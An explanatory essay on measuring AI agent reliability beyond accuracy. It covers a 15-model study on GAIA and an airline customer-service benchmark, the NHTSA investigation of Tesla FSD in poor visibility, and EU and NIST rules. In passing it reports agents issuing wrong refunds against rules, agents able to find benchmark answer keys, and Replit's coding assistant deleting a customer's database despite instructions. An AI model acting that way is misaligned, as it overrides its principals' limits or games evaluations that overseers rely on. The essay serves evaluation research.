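### Fifteen models working as agents

Rabanser and colleagues provide good evidence on that last condition. They built agents on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest include GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest include GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

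The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for an airline and can issue refunds and change bookings. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

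Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where a model allowed it, the researchers switched off random word choice, so that differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also ran the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated faults and changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was. They used another language model to check the records of the agents' work for broken rules and rate the severity of each violation as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

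The overall score is a plain average:

overall reliability = (consistency + robustness + predictability) / 3

Consistency measures how much the outcome, steps and cost vary between runs. Robustness averages the results for rewording, faults and changed formats, and predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave rule-breaking out of the overall average because averaging would still give a high score to an agent that behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic damage the other 1%.

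Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to solve a task.

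Calibration improved noticeably, and the newest models broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most agents did almost as well with faults and changed formats as without them, so those two tests now help little in choosing between them. Rewording still affected some agents much more than others. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

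Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately trained for calibration and rule-following, but they can't confirm this because the companies keep their training methods private. They also tested only one agent design on each benchmark. There were 26 airline tasks, so each task counts for almost 4 percentage points.

### What the separate scores add to accuracy

The team publishes its scores in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. It covers the same 15 models, so it does not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes two problems the team fixed after the first version of the study. The original formula gave a task zero for consistency unless all five runs had the same outcome. On GAIA, agents could find the correct answers in a folder they had access to or on websites that host copies of the benchmark.

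The first problem made agents look less consistent than they were. *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the first version, gave outcome consistency scores between 0.30 and 0.75. The tracker now shows 0.55 to 0.87, partly because it includes newer models. With the corrected formula, a task scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two do. Nine of the 15 agents score about 0.7, so 31% to 47% of their tasks had mixed outcomes, which is still a lot for an airline whose customers expect the same answer to the same question.

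Across the 15 agents, the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability is 0.92, calculated from the tracker's figures. This doesn't show that better models improve on every measure, because accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and only 0.31 with robustness. With so few agents, the robustness figure could easily be due to chance.

Part of the link between accuracy and predictability is arithmetic. The least accurate agent succeeded on 16.7% of tasks and had a calibration error of 64 points. The agent with the highest overall reliability succeeded on 74.6% and had an error of 7 points. If both were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence was almost the same, about 81% and 82%. The more reliable agent may therefore be well calibrated mainly because it succeeds often enough to justify that confidence.

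The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy also depends on how one compares the two scales. Between these two agents, accuracy rises by 58 points and overall reliability by only 18. But the less accurate agent already scored 0.69 for reliability, so it had less room to improve there than in accuracy. The more accurate agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller for accuracy and 58% smaller for reliability, a much narrower difference. The results on GAIA are better evidence of a lag, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

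The table shows four of the 15 agents.

| Agent | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Discrimination | Robustness to rewording | Tasks with no broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable overall | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 98% |
| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 99% |
| Least consistent in outcome | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.96 | 91% |
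| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 67% |

The least accurate agent has high outcome consistency because it fails the same tasks every time. A company that set a minimum for consistency alone could therefore approve an agent that rarely succeeds.

Testing discrimination (how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures) separately from accuracy could change which agent an airline deploys. The most accurate agent has the joint lowest discrimination of all 15, barely better than chance. Suppose staff take over the 30% of tasks in which the agent is least confident and get them all right. If confidence is roughly normally distributed among both successes and failures, the most accurate agent would leave about 13 failures per 100 tasks, and the most reliable one about 11. Without staff, the most accurate agent would be the better choice, with 20 failures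 per 100 tasks compared with 25.

Other scores would affect the choice of agent less. If the airline required an outcome consistency of at least 0.80 and no broken rules in at least 95% of tasks, three agents would qualify, all among the four most accurate.

### A driver-assistance system in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation of Tesla shows what can happen when a deployed system does not detect that its performance has deteriorated. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes the car but relies on the driver to take over when necessary. Its only view of the road comes from cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in 2021, it added software meant to detect when that view has deteriorated.

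The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies to the agency revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

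Tesla started work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA has moved the investigation to a more detailed stage, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and six more incidents that may be related.

The case fits the argument for separate treatment well. The system allegedly fails to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver, which is a different fault from driving badly in fog. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) drew the same distinction. A high average score for recognising vehicles would not show whether the warning comes in time.

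However, the nine crashes don't show how dangerous FSD is in fog or glare without the number of miles driven in poor visibility. The count may also be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly. The case also doesn't show that better test results would have prevented the crashes, since NHTSA's documents don't compare test scores with crash rates. The investigation is still open, and NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles are defective.

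Some of the missing evidence may come from Tesla's answers to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The July 2026 request asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. With those answers, investigators could compare versions of the software on the same measures. But the request does not separate mileage in fog from mileage in clear weather, so the answers would not be enough to calculate a crash rate for fog.

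On the day of that letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency cited the low hazard demonstrated. Evidence from the road can therefore count in a system's favour, though this investigation took four years.

Outsiders have much less information than the regulator. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report that redactions in the federal records raise questions about what the public can learn from them. The records identify crashes in which one of Tesla's driver-assistance systems, Autopilot or FSD, was reportedly switched on, but that alone does not show that the system caused the crash.

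### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate requirements. Under Article 15, as adopted in 2024, a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, must achieve an appropriate level of each throughout its life. Its provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The robustness requirement covers errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and backup systems can help to meet it. The cybersecurity requirement covers attacks, including adversarial examples. Article 15 sets no numerical minimum for any of these properties and does not mention calibration.

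These requirements do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date and puts the start of some other high-risk rules in 2028. It will therefore be some time before anyone can compare incidents from before and after the requirements take effect.

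The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats being "valid and reliable" as the foundation of a trustworthy system. NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. It defines robustness separately, as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances.

NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests for language models nevertheless concentrates on capability. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asks NIST to add repeated runs, reworded inputs and stated confidence. It also asks that test reports state whether a person will review the system's output, since 90% accuracy may be enough for an assistant but not for a system that acts alone. The comment comes from the same researchers as the agent study and recommends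 their own methods, so it is not independent support for those methods.

Both sets of rules give developers a reason to measure more than accuracy. But a developer can measure a property, document it and release the system anyway, unless someone decides what result is good enough.

### Failure targets for the whole system

Aviation regulators require failures to be rarer the more harm they could cause. Engineers sort possible failures into classes from minor to catastrophic, and the limit of one per billion flight hours applies only to catastrophic ones. Standards for industrial control systems also link the permitted rate of dangerous failures to their consequences, and analysts of nuclear plants estimate both how often an accident would occur and how much radiation people would receive.

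Aircraft manufacturers separately test whether hardware withstands extreme temperatures, vibration and lightning, and they have to show that flight-critical software behaves the same way every time. These tests provide evidence that the aircraft can meet its overall safety target, but a good result on one test does not show that the aircraft is safe.

Suppose, for example, that a fleet of cars with driver assistance loses track of the car ahead 100 times in glare and warns the driver in time on 90 of those occasions. Drivers crash 1% of the time after a timely warning and 20% of the time without one. The table shows how the expected number of crashes would change.

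| Case | Crashes after a warning | Crashes without a warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90 × 1% = 0.90 | 10 × 20% = 2.00 | 2.90 |
| Warnings in 95% of cases instead of 90% | 95 × 1% = 0.95 | 5 × 20% = 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Half as many losses of the car ahead | 45 × 1% = 0.45 | 5 × 20% = 1.00 | 1.45 |
| Half as many losses, but less attentive drivers | 45 × 1% = 0.45 | 5 × 40% = 2.00 | 2.45 |

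Improving the warnings by five percentage points prevents about a third of the crashes, although the system loses track of the car ahead as often as before. A test that measured only recognition of vehicles would miss that improvement. But the last row shows that most of the safety benefit of a better score disappears if drivers pay less attention because the system rarely fails. Only a test that includes drivers could detect this.

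Agents are harder to assess this way. Rabanser and colleagues note that a conventional reliability figure requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and stated operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. For example, an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, and nobody can list in advance every web page it will read. An agent that only handles refunds for one airline comes closer to meeting these requirements, because the airline can record the requests it receives and define a wrong refund as a failure.

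Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high would need to be between 99.9% and 99.999% accurate before its other properties stopped mattering. At 99.999%, an agent that handled a million tasks a day would still fail at ten of them. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens in those ten cases, as it does in aviation. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach such accuracy. They concede that reliability would reach 100% in about three years if its recent trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be as hard as the one before.

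### Whether better scores mean fewer incidents

Neither the agent study nor the Tesla investigation compares test scores with the rate of incidents in use. The agent study does discuss incidents that fit its categories, including one in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. A tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a calibration test would have exposed the chatbot's misplaced confidence.

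This is plausible, but matching a test to a failure after the fact is easier than predicting the failure. The argument would be stronger if chatbots with poor calibration scores had gone on to mislead more customers than those with good scores. The chatbot may also simply have had the wrong policy in its data, in which case the airline could have found the mistake by checking its answers against the policy.

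Safety engineering offers indirect support for separate testing. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton researchers credit aviation's anonymous incident reports with enormous gains in safety. But aviation combined those reports with certification, backup systems and training, so its record does not show how much separate tests of components contributed. Incident reports also differ from tests in that they reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

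Better evidence would require a record of each system's test scores before release and its incidents afterwards. The record would need to include which version was running, under what conditions, and how much it was used in those conditions. All companies would need to use the same definition of an incident, and the record should include near misses, since serious accidents are rare.

Even good records could mislead researchers, because new versions usually improve in several ways at once. If a car's software becomes better at both recognising vehicles and detecting glare, a fall in crashes does not show which improvement was responsible. In the clearest test, the company would randomly assign customers one of two versions with equal accuracy but different scores for, say, discrimination, and count the incidents with each. To find out whether testing itself helps, researchers would also have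 to record what developers did with the results.

Such a comparison needs more incidents than the Tesla investigation has. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version halves the rate of incidents, researchers would need about 46 incidents with the worse version and 23 with the better one. If the worse version crashed once per 10 million miles, each version would have to drive about 460 million miles.

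Comparing two versions of an agent on common incidents would take much less time. If one version breaks a rule in 2% of tasks and the other in 1%, about 2,300 tasks with each would be enough, which a busy customer-service system might handle in a day. But a link between scores and wrong refunds might not hold for rarer and worse failures, such as when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a customer's database despite instructions not to. If one version failed this way once in a million tasks and the other half as often, the comparison would take about 46 million tasks with each.
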